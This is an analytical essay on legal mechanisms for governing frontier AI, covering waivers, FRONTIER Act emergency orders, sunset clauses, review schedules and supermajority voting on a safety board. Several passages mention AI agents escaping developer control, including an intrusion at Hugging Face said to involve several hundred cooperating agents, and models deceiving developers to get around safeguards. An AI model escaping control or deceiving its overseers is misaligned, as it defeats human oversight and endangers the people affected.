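Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The review covers, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the requirement for a legal review. Stating what can't be waived is sensible. However, the directive doesn't end the waiver when the urgent need ends, which may be after six weeks. Congress has used its annual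 defence acts to require reports on autonomous weapons, which provide some of the outside notice that the directive lacks.

The SANDBOX Act would go furthest. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule for its AI product. The office would pass the request to the agency that enforces the rule. If the agency missed its 90-day deadline, it would be treated as having no objection. If it refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule it.

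That last step turns a waiver into an override, because the director, who works for the president, would overrule the agency that Congress put in charge of the rule. The decision would look like a routine ruling on one application, and Congress might learn of it only months later in an annual report. The bill also asks the director to suggest which waived rules Congress should change or repeal, so a successful exception could become the new rule. That could help identify outdated rules, but most of the evidence would come from companies that wanted the rules removed.

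Only the budget office's memorandum lets the public routinely count waivers, because it requires agencies to publish a summary of each one. Even so, a low count can mislead, because an agency can also avoid the required practices by deciding that a use isn't high-impact after all or by calling it a small pilot. A useful count would therefore show how many systems were subject to the rule, how many escaped it by each route and how long each exception lasted.

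### An emergency brake for one model

The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill on frontier models, contains the most detailed American proposal for tightening restrictions in a single case. Section 8 of the bill as introduced would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

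A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out what amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

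The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a lawyer for the government could argue that the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close. Fathom seems to read the trigger more narrowly, since it wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A court might have to decide which reading is right. The difference is large, because any model that could help build a weapon tomorrow arguably presents the risk today.

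The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary can't issue another one for much the same activity unless the facts are materially different.
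4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

A company can shorten a provisional order by asking for a hearing quickly. If it applies on the first day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the order ends about a week before the 45-day limit. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, and three renewals would keep a model off the market for more than a year. He must therefore review the order each time it is due to expire, but it may not end then. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it if the company meets them or the danger has passed. The company can apply to have the order lifted at any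 time and must get an answer within 14 days.

The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, where he must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary or someone he picks serves as the hearing officer. In court the burden effectively moves to the company, because a judge can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. No court can review a provisional order until a final order has followed it, unless the company challenges the law itself as unconstitutional.

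Four congressional committees would get a copy of each order, with the reasons, within three days, but the public would see only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The Secretary could therefore issue a provisional order in the week of a product launch and let it lapse after 45 days, without ever publishing it and before an ordinary legal challenge reached a judge. The company and members of Congress could complain publicly, but a company that expects to need the Secretary's goodwill might keep quiet.

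The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers, and a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official, but wouldn't need that official's agreement. The verifiers and the Under Secretary could therefore make it harder for the Secretary to claim ignorance of a risk, but they couldn't require or block action.

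Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of June's improvised order on Fable 5, but an official who used export controls and cited foreign espionage rather than catastrophic risk could argue that the clause didn't apply.

Trahan's November revision does not appear to change any of this, though nobody outside her office can confirm that without the revised text. Lau and colleagues and Broadband Breakfast report changes to the treatment of state laws, incident reporting and audits, but mention none to the emergency orders.

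A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would also make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, which section 8 assumes they already have. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

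But the Kill Switch bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The intrusion at Hugging Face began inside a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered it. Section 8 covers development and internal use, so it could have applied. The two bills could also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would stop officials from using any other law for the same purpose unless that law expressly mentions section 8. If Congress passed both without a cross-reference, a company could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was unenforceable.

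### The invented model on both routes

If the country in the invented case had a waiver power like Article 46, the board would first have to be satisfied that the company's new safeguards met its standard. A waiver could then let a few power companies use the model to find flaws in their own networks while the full tests continued. This modest exception would give the board evidence about how the safeguards perform.

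Under a power like the one in the SANDBOX Act, the company could appeal the board's refusal to a government official. If the official reversed it, the company could sell the model for two years, and perhaps for ten. The minister would then get the release he wanted before the election, without the published reasons and legislative debate that an override would require.

Now suppose the country has no board, only a power like section 8. The company's verifier finds the hacking ability and reports it within 72 hours, and the minister issues a provisional order on 15 March. The company argues at a hearing that its safeguards work. If the minister disagrees, he must issue a final order by 29 April, which expires by 28 July. The company may then release the model unless he makes a fresh written finding about the safeguards, which testers will by then have had four months to examine. He would have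 to make that finding in the middle of the campaign for the October election.

If nobody acts, a blocked model therefore stays off the market for lack of a waiver, while a restricted model returns to the market when the emergency order expires. A minister who wants a model released but doesn't want the blame would much prefer the emergency route, since he only needs to let the order expire. Requiring him to publish his reasons for not renewing it would remove this advantage.

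### Should releasing be harder than blocking?

The usual argument for making waivers harder to get than emergency orders is that a mistaken block mostly causes delay, whereas nobody can undo the harm to patients from an attack on a hospital network.

A rough calculation shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and blocking a safe one for three months would do 5. Blocking is then the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%, so an official who waits for proof will wait too long. But if blocking a safe model would do 25 units of harm, the chance has to be above 20%.

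The losses from a block grow each month, while testers should be learning more. It therefore makes sense to let an official impose a short block on weak evidence but require much better evidence for a long one. Section 8 partly does this by requiring a preliminary determination first and a full finding later. However, each renewal requires only the same kind of finding, so the official formally needs no more evidence to justify the ninth month than the fourth.

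Several American proposals instead make loosening the default. The SANDBOX Act would treat an agency's silence as consent. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) describes the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release, usually within 30 days, but the company could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Even the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing threshold at which the law applies to a model. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

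If the company wins by default when the regulator misses a deadline, understaffing alone can't block a product. But a government can then get models released by cutting the regulator's staff. A better rule might block only the riskiest uses when a review is late, or give the regulator one extension if it publishes the reason.

The argument from irreversible harm also applies to blocks, which can do permanent damage. A small developer may run out of money in 90 days. Attackers may exploit a flaw that the blocked model would have found. Ministers will tend to undercount these losses because the people who would have been protected never know it, so fewer voters get angry than after an accident.

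Officials can also use emergency powers to punish a company. An official who controls a 45-day block that courts can't ordinarily review may never need to use it, because he can mention it while asking for something else, such as a better price on a government contract or less public criticism. This most worries companies with few friends in government, which may be the ones whose warnings about AI are most inconvenient. Officials can also use waivers to reward a friendly company with an exception while its rivals wait.

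None of this is a convincing reason to do without an emergency power. The threat of an order is most useful for bullying when nobody else will see the order, so the obvious fix is to publish every provisional order when it ends, with dangerous details removed, and to let a court review it even if no final order followed. The law could also require the Secretary to publish the Under Secretary's advice with each final order. This would resemble the board's statement in Australia's central bank law, but would be weaker because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary.

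It would also help to base the hurdles on whether a decision can be undone, instead of on whether it loosens or tightens the rules. If a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access to 20 named customers, it can cut them off within minutes. A waiver for that sort of release could be quick, provided it expires and the company reports what happens. But once a company publishes the model for download, a two-year waiver is permanent in practice. A legislature could exclude such releases from the waiver power, so that a minister who wanted to allow one would have to use the override and defend it in public.

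## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act each restrict one model and lapse after 45 or 90 days. A legislature can also use a sunset clause to set an end date for a whole rule, or for a body's power to make rules. Opponents can then end the rule by blocking the vote to renew it, without having to win a vote to repeal it.

### The same votes, a different result

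Suppose the invented country's legislature has two chambers of 100 members each, and the law that lets the AI safety authority block models expires after three years unless both chambers vote to renew it. The lower chamber votes 60 to 40 in favour, but the upper chamber votes 52 to 48 against, so the power lapses. Without an expiry date, those 52 members would have needed the lower chamber's agreement to repeal the law, and the lower chamber would have refused.

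The result also depends on the reversion point, which is the rule that applies if the law expires. In a hypothetical example, strictness is scored from 0 to 10, where 0 is no rule, 3 is an older law that only makes companies notify the authority before a release, 6 is the expiring law, and 10 is a ban on new frontier models until the legislature agrees on something else. The middle member of the lower chamber, whose vote decides, wants 6, and the middle member of the upper chamber wants 2. Each votes for the option closer to their preference.

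| What applies if nobody acts | Simple vote on keeping the current rule | Lower chamber makes a final offer | Upper chamber makes a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The older notification law (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A ban on new models (10) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The current rule, because it never expires (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the simple vote, the upper chamber lets the rule lapse if the alternative is no rule or the older law, but renews it if the alternative is a ban.

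Bargaining changes some of these results. If the alternative is no rule, the upper chamber will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from its preferred 2 as 0 is, so the lower chamber can save a weaker version of the law. If the alternative is the older law, the final rule is weaker still, even though this fallback is slightly stricter than no rule. The lower chamber gets only 3, because the upper chamber already has nearly what it wants and will concede less.

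A ban doesn't reliably help those who want strict rules either. If the upper chamber makes the final offer, the lower chamber will accept a rule as weak as 2 because rejecting it would stop every release. Only the permanent law keeps the current rule in every column, but it would do so even if new evidence showed that the rule was wrong.

Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* reaches a similar conclusion. In his model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable, and not on the temporary policy itself. Renewal in the US involves more of these key people than in the invented legislature, because the president must sign it and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

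### The case for temporary laws

A legislature responding to a newly recognised risk knows little about it, so it may do far too much or far too little. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) argues that legislatures should rely more on temporary statutes in such cases. These give lawmakers a set time to return to the subject, and Gersen expects them to use more and better information then. An expiry date also limits how long a mistake in either direction can last.

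He also points out that temporary laws strengthen the legislature against the executive and give later majorities some of the control that today's majority would otherwise keep. But a sunset clause also weakens the independence that the legislature created an AI safety authority to have, because a board whose powers expire next year has a good reason not to offend anyone who will vote on renewing them.

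Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker make a related argument about agencies in general. When Congress is deadlocked, agencies stretch old statutes to deal with new problems. They argue that Congress would have a reason to update those statutes if the agencies' main powers expired regularly (The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes their proposal).

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that lawmakers tend to gain neither better information nor more flexibility from sunset clauses, and that temporary laws harm the political process. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, find her argument convincing for tax law but think she applies it too broadly.

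But routine renewal is a problem outside tax law. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. This was a temporary response to a newly recognised risk, much as Gersen recommends. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. It kept extending the remaining powers until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate couldn't agree on a renewal. Lawmakers may have learned by 2006 that the 14 provisions worked, but we can't tell from the votes alone.

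Another objection is that lobbyists return at every expiry date. A company with a permanent lobbying office can contest each renewal cheaply, while voters who were frightened by an incident may have forgotten it three years later. A sunset clause on an AI safety rule therefore probably favours companies that want the rule gone. George Yin, a law professor whose work the University of Virginia summarises, thinks temporary laws should reduce spending on lobbying, because a benefit that lasts three years is worth less to a company than a permanent one. That may be true of any single vote, but a temporary law can come up for renewal many times.

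Expiry dates also make planning harder. A company that expects the authority's powers to lapse in 18 months may put off hiring a testing team. The authority's testers may leave for more secure jobs in the final year, when the legislature most needs them to explain what they have learned.

### What happened in Texas

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. About a third of these states later repealed or suspended their laws. Reviewing dozens of licensing boards took a lot of legislators' time and didn't often save much money.

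Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. About 130 agencies there have an expiry date, which usually comes every 12 years. Before an agency's date arrives, the staff of a special commission study it and hold hearings, and the commission recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Texas has abolished more than 90 agencies this way, around 40 of them completely and the rest with at least some of their work moved elsewhere.

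About two agencies a year have been abolished, and many were small or inactive. But abolition is only part of the purpose, since most bills that continue an agency also change how it works. The expiry date makes legislators deal with the commission's report, which they could otherwise ignore.

A sunset clause also lets legislators use the renewal bill as leverage for other legislation. In 2017 five Texas agencies, including the medical board that licenses doctors, came close to expiring because the Senate's presiding officer used their renewal to press for a bill restricting which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, where the legislature renewed the agencies without passing that bill. Two years later, the legislature failed to renew the state plumbing board because members disagreed about whether to merge it into another agency. The governor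 kept the board open with emergency powers he still held because of a 2017 hurricane.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 cross-state study he wrote with a colleague. Sunset clauses on agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the size and durability of those gains varied considerably between states. The results suggest that sunset clauses on individual rules helped only where legislators actually reviewed the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted.

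Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes regulatory reform. States also choose whether to adopt sunset laws, so those that do may differ in other ways that help their economies. Economic gains are a poor measure of an AI safety rule, because the figures would not show a disaster that the rule prevented. The finding about credibility is more useful here. If everyone knows the legislature will renew a rule automatically, the expiry date does little except create a chance that the rule will lapse by accident.

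### A cyber law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information about hacking threats with each other and with the US government. It protects them from lawsuits for doing so, including under competition law. Congress set the law to expire after ten years. Both parties broadly support it, but it has lapsed twice since September 2025.

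| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Renewed the law on 12 November, until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | Renewed it on 3 February, until 30 September |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it in time, until 11 December |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the dates of the first lapse, and Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) gives those of the second. Congress backdated the February renewal to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

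Hardly anyone in this dispute wants the country to go without the legal protections, which is the default if the law isn't renewed. The main obstacle to renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He says he will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment that stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has this leverage because the law expires, and he couldn't have demanded much in return for leaving a permanent law alone.

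Congress got around him by putting short extensions in spending bills, so the law's survival came to depend on budget fights. The first lapse began with a government shutdown. The House put a ten-year renewal into its annual defence bill, but in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, voting 50–46 in favour when 60 votes were needed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's total cost. In late November the law was still due to expire on 11 December.

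The lapses seem to have done less harm than predicted. Experts had warned that companies might share up to 80% less with the government, according to The Cipher Brief. About a month into the first lapse, an official at the federal cybersecurity agency said sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). Computer Weekly concluded that the effect had been limited. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in.

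None of these people published a count, and the official had a reason to sound reassuring. Companies also expected Congress to renew the law soon, which it did, so a lapse that looked permanent could have a much larger effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law.

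Congress has renewed the law three times and changed only its expiration date, which is the more discouraging result for supporters of sunset clauses. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't specifically address AI and that its definitions miss some equipment attackers now target. The House's ten-year version would add a definition of AI. Daniel wants it to cover distillation attacks too, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

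Gersen could fairly reply that the expiry did get people to write better versions. But the deadline also pushed lawmakers to pass something quickly, and an extension was the quickest thing to pass. Meanwhile, 35 business associations had to lobby for a law that few people oppose. Roll Call suggested in October that lawmakers could negotiate an updated law if Democrats won control of the Senate and the committee, so an election may do more to end the deadlock than anything in the law's design.

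Renewal of an AI safety law with an expiry date could get caught in an unrelated dispute in the same way. In the invented case, the authority might lose its power to block models because one senator wanted something for farmers. A ban on new models would also be a dangerous reversion point, since a quarrel about farm subsidies could then stop every release in the country.

### Reviews without a deadline for the rule

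A review clause avoids this danger because the rule stays in force whatever happens to the review, so nobody gains by delaying. But the review doesn't require anyone to make a decision, and a government that dislikes the report can ignore it.

The EU AI Act relies on reviews. As adopted in 2024, its Article 112 gives the European Commission several deadlines:

- Every year, for as long as its five-year grant of delegated power lasts, the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.
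- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add new areas of high-risk use, extend the transparency rules or improve supervision. By the same date it must also evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act, including how the EU enforces it and whether it needs a separate agency.

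The yearly assessment covers uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the duties of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Article 112 doesn't require a full evaluation of the rules until 2029, though the Commission can adjust some of the technical criteria for those models sooner.

The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and it decides whether they are needed. Parliament can ask it for a proposal but can't normally introduce a bill itself. The Commission also runs the AI Office, so it reports on its own department and decides whether to act on the report. Article 112 requires the Commission to take account of findings from Parliament, member states and other bodies, which at least gives critics a way to influence the review.

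The results of a review also depend on what the reviewer can do alone. If the Commission finds that the list of high-risk uses is out of date, it can amend the list itself under its delegated power, subject to objections. If it finds that a new practice should be banned, Parliament and the member states must pass a new law. The first change can therefore happen within months, while the second may take years.

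The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower review. Congress's auditors would report every year on the market for independent verifiers and on whether those verifiers remained independent of the AI industry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The auditors would also recommend ways to protect that independence, but Congress would not have to adopt the recommendations.

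The statute could require legislators to vote on the main recommendations within 60 sitting days of each review report, with the existing rule continuing if the vote failed. Legislators would then have to take a public position, as they do under a sunset clause, but a deadlock couldn't cause the rule to lapse. Party leaders could still hold the vote late at night and defeat every recommendation, though there would be a record that they had done so.

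### Three years without state laws

A sunset clause can also apply to a law that stops others from regulating. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have preempted, or displaced, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The preemption would have ended three years after enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

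Here the expiry date helps people who want more regulation. If Congress did nothing for three years, states could enforce their own rules again, so companies that wanted to keep preemption would have to win a new vote. Critics still objected to preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" and said it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling.

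Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would also have ended the authorities of CAISI, the federal testing centre, after three years. CAISI would have licensed the independent organisations that audit AI companies. If both the preemption and CAISI's authorities expired, companies would face separate laws in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere, while safety advocates would lose federal licensing of auditors.

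Both sides would then have a reason to make a deal, because each would lose something without one. But as the two-chamber example shows, the side that makes the final offer can do very well when the fallback is bad for everyone. Congress might also extend everything for a few months in a spending bill, as it did with the 2015 cyber law. States would then remain blocked even though Congress had never examined whether the federal rules worked.

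The end of preemption can also revive outdated state laws, because a law still on the books normally becomes enforceable again. A state that had expected three years of preemption might not have updated its law, so a safety standard from 2025 could return in 2030. The draft could have reduced this risk by ending preemption in two stages, first letting states pass new laws and then, some months later, enforce them.

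The sponsors split the draft into separate bills in July, and the safety rules moved to the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption is narrower, covering catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office stated the three-year limit in its summary of the June draft but mentions no expiry date in its official summary of the July bill. This suggests the sponsors dropped the limit, although the summary may have left the clause out. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentioned three years in September, but it was describing the June draft.

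If the time limit has gone, states would need an Act of Congress to recover these powers, which opponents could block in either chamber. States would therefore be conceding much more than under a three-year pause, even though the July bill covers fewer state laws. Trahan's November revision would make the time limit less important, because it would let stricter state laws stand.

### How much changes between dates

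Whether three years is short depends on how fast the subject changes. One measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The table shows how much the horizon would grow between decisions if it doubled every four months or every seven.

| Period | Where it appears | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
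|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Final emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | Yearly assessment under Article 112 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | Preemption in the June draft | 512 times | 35 times |
| 4 years | Longer reviews under Article 112 | 4,096 times | 116 times |
| 5 years | Overrides under Canada's section 33 | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

If a model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it would reach a full working day after one year, about 13 working weeks after three, and roughly 16 working years after five. Nobody knows how to test a horizon that long. These figures extrapolate an assumed trend and are not a forecast, and the trend could slow down or stop long before the five years are up. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into more danger, since a model could use it for harmless work such as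 writing accounting software.

Even on the slower trend, however, three years looks like a long time to leave a rule in place. A legislature that chose three years because it sounded cautious would be assuming that the rule could cope with models 35 times as capable on this measure, or that somebody would revise it earlier.

More frequent decisions have a cost too. In the testing example, suppose the right testing period drifts away from the rule by d months every month until the next review, which resets the rule correctly. The harm in any month is again the squared error. If reviews happen every T months and each costs R, the average loss per month is

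d²T²/3 + R/T

The first part is the harm from an outdated rule, and the second is the burden of reviewing it. The total is smallest when T, the gap between reviews, is the cube root of 3R/(2d²). If d is 0.5 and R is 36 (the harm a six-month error does in one month), the best gap is six months.

If the evidence changes twice as fast, the best gap between reviews falls from six months to 3.8, so reviews should become more frequent but not twice as frequent. If each review costs eight times as much, the best gap doubles to a year. This matters because a vote in two chambers costs far more than a report by a board's own testers.

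It makes sense to use both scheduled reviews and a sunset clause, on different timetables. The board could review its technical standards every few months and change them itself, while the legislature decided every five years or so whether the board should keep its powers. Legislators would then be judging whether the board had done its job well, which they can do better than they can judge a test of a model's hacking ability. The powers could still lapse by accident, so the law might extend them once, for one year, if the legislature hadn't voted in time.

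### Calling a review early

The formula assumes that the evidence changes steadily, but evidence shocks can come between reviews. If the authority in the invented case reviewed its rules every January, it would not have considered July's intrusion at Hugging Face until six months later. By then, with a four-month doubling time, the task horizon would have grown to about 2.8 times its July length.

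A statute can deal with this by setting a deadline for the next review and listing events that trigger it sooner. For example, the board might have to reopen its rule within 30 days if a model escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of the information needed to trigger early reviews. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary for AI Security, including loss of control and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. The Under Secretary would also write the rules under the Act and could revise them after a report, but the official summary mentions no duty to consider revising them.

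A review that depends on a company's report may start too late. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, almost two months before the company disclosed the intrusion. The statute could therefore let others call a review, such as any three of the board's nine members. Companies should probably have the same right when they have new evidence that a rule is too strict, because otherwise early reviews would only tighten the rules. To prevent constant requests, the board could refuse to reopen a question it had decided in the past three months unless someone produced new facts.

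A quick review can make errors because it ends before important facts are known. A 30-day review that began with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 would have ended on 20 August, while most accounts still described one or two agents. An early review should therefore make only a temporary change, and the old rule should return unless a second decision soon afterwards keeps the change. If the second decision had come 60 days later, on 19 October, the board could have considered the evidence that several hundred agents had worked together.

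## Supermajority requirements

A board is less likely to make a rash decision in a quick review if it needs more than a bare majority to change its rules. In the hypothetical case, the law could require seven of the authority's nine members to agree before the authority shortens its testing period. Whether this helps depends on why the members disagree and whether evidence can change their minds.

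### How extra votes resist temptation

Dal Bó (2006), in *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*, showed that a supermajority rule can achieve the same result as appointing Rogoff's strict central banker. In his model, a large committee of randomly appointed members sees a shock and then votes on policy. A small temptation persuades only the members who were already close to favoring a change, so the proposal fails, while a large shock persuades almost everyone and the proposal passes. If the members can be ranked from most to least willing to act, some voting threshold makes the committee behave like the strict policymaker the typical citizen would have chosen.

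A strict policymaker is strict even about decisions that involve no temptation, whereas a committee can decide those by simple majority. Dal Bó presents this as the committee's main advantage. An earlier version of the paper, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), explains that the supermajority requirement works by favouring the status quo. It also extends the argument to taxes on capital, where a government may promise low taxes to attract factories and then want to raise them once the factories are built.

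In a hypothetical example, the nine members of the AI safety authority score the evidence for shortening the testing period. One member would agree to shorten it at a score of 1, another at 2, and so on up to 9. The median member would agree at 5, and the example assumes that this member's considered view is right. When tempted, perhaps before an election, every member scores the evidence two points too high.

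| True strength of the evidence | Votes for change without temptation | Votes under temptation | Votes under temptation if three members never agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

If the law requires seven votes rather than five, the tempted board waits to change the rule until the true score is 5, the right point, instead of changing it too soon, at 3.

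Dal Bó found that the best threshold is higher when temptation is stronger. In the example, a three-point temptation would require eight votes. He also found that the threshold is higher when members think alike. If their views ran from 3 to 7, half a point apart, each extra vote required would delay the change by only half a point, so the board would need all nine votes to cancel a two-point temptation. If all nine members agreed at exactly 5, no voting rule would help, because temptation would lead them all to support the change at the same point.

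The best threshold is lower when the economy is more volatile, because stubbornness then does more harm. In the example, it is also lower if only some decisions involve temptation. Without temptation, a board that needs seven votes waits until the evidence reaches 7, two points too late. If the harm is the error squared and half of all decisions involve temptation, requiring either five or seven votes gives an average loss of 2, while requiring six gives a loss of 1. In general, the best number of votes is five plus twice the share of decisions that involve temptation.

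### Do real boards vote like this?

There is some evidence that pressure affects a whole committee at once. *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design* (Vandenbussche, 2006) describes a study of Federal Reserve votes from 1966 to 1996, which found that members leaned towards lower interest rates as elections approached.

But the example also assumes that members vote independently, and central bankers often don't. In another study that Vandenbussche cites, only about 8% of votes by Federal Reserve policymakers between 1978 and 2000 were dissents. By tradition, members opposed the chair only when they found the chair's view unacceptable. If an AI safety board worked that way, it would reach seven votes as soon as the chair gave in. Asking members to write down their views before the chair speaks might help.

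The record can't settle how well a formal supermajority works in such a body, because central bank laws typically provide for simple majority voting.

Dal Bó's committee members are also drawn at random, whereas a government would appoint the board. If ministers replaced the three most reluctant members with people who would agree at a score of 1, the board under temptation would reach seven votes at a true score of 2, earlier than the original board would have reached five.

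Ministers could also enlarge the board. In 2004 Hungary's parliament let the prime minister nominate four new members to the central bank's rate-setting committee, which diluted the governor's power. If a government added four members to the nine-member AI board, a requirement of "seven votes" would become a simple majority of 13. A legislature should therefore write the requirement as a share of the members and also fix the size of the board.

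### When the votes never come

The last column of the table shows what happens if the three most reluctant members refuse to relax the rule whatever the evidence. The other six eventually agree, but the law requires seven votes, so the board never acts, even at a score of 9. If the law required six votes, the tempted board would act at a true score of 4, only slightly too soon. A single vote can therefore determine whether the board is ever able to act, and the legislature has to set the requirement before it knows who will sit on the board.

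Supermajority requirements depend on members disagreeing about how much evidence is enough, and they fail when some members won't accept any evidence, which is a common result of polarisation. If each party appoints loyalists to a safety board, and one party has promised its voters never to relax the rules (or never to tighten them), the requirement mainly gives that party a veto.

Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet note that bargaining in a polarised legislature can end in gridlock even on desirable policies, which is one reason to delegate. A legislature that delegates to escape gridlock may bring it back by making the agency's decisions subject to a two-thirds vote.

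### Which rule the requirement protects

When a board votes on changing an existing rule, the reversion point is the rule already in force. A seven-vote requirement protects people who worry about dangerous models if that rule requires six months of testing, and companies that want to release models if it requires one month.

The legislature could require seven board votes to shorten the testing period but only five to lengthen it. That makes sense if the board is usually tempted to shorten it. After a frightening incident, however, five alarmed members could lengthen the period on thin evidence, and the board would then need seven votes to undo the change. A few such incidents could leave the country with a testing period that most members thought too long.

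Knowing that a decision will become the new status quo can also restrain members before they vote. In *Committees as substitutes for commitment*, each decision becomes the default for the next one. If the members have different preferences, a chair with strong control over the agenda can then commit to a policy that a lone policymaker would abandon. Members of an AI board who were tempted to allow a short testing period for one launch might decide against it if they knew a few colleagues could keep it short permanently.

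Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, points out that theories of voting usually compare simple majorities with larger or smaller ones and overlook whether a law requires a majority of the members who vote or a majority of all members. The second is stricter because staying at home has the same effect as voting no. The European Parliament must meet this stricter requirement to stop the Commission from changing the AI Act.

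### The EU: hard to stop the Commission

A delegated act is a measure by which the European Commission changes or supplements the less essential parts of a law without going through the full legislative process. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use one to amend the list of high-risk uses or the threshold of computing power above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 97* page, sets out the procedure:

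1. The Commission consults experts from each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.
3. Either of them has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both say that they won't object.

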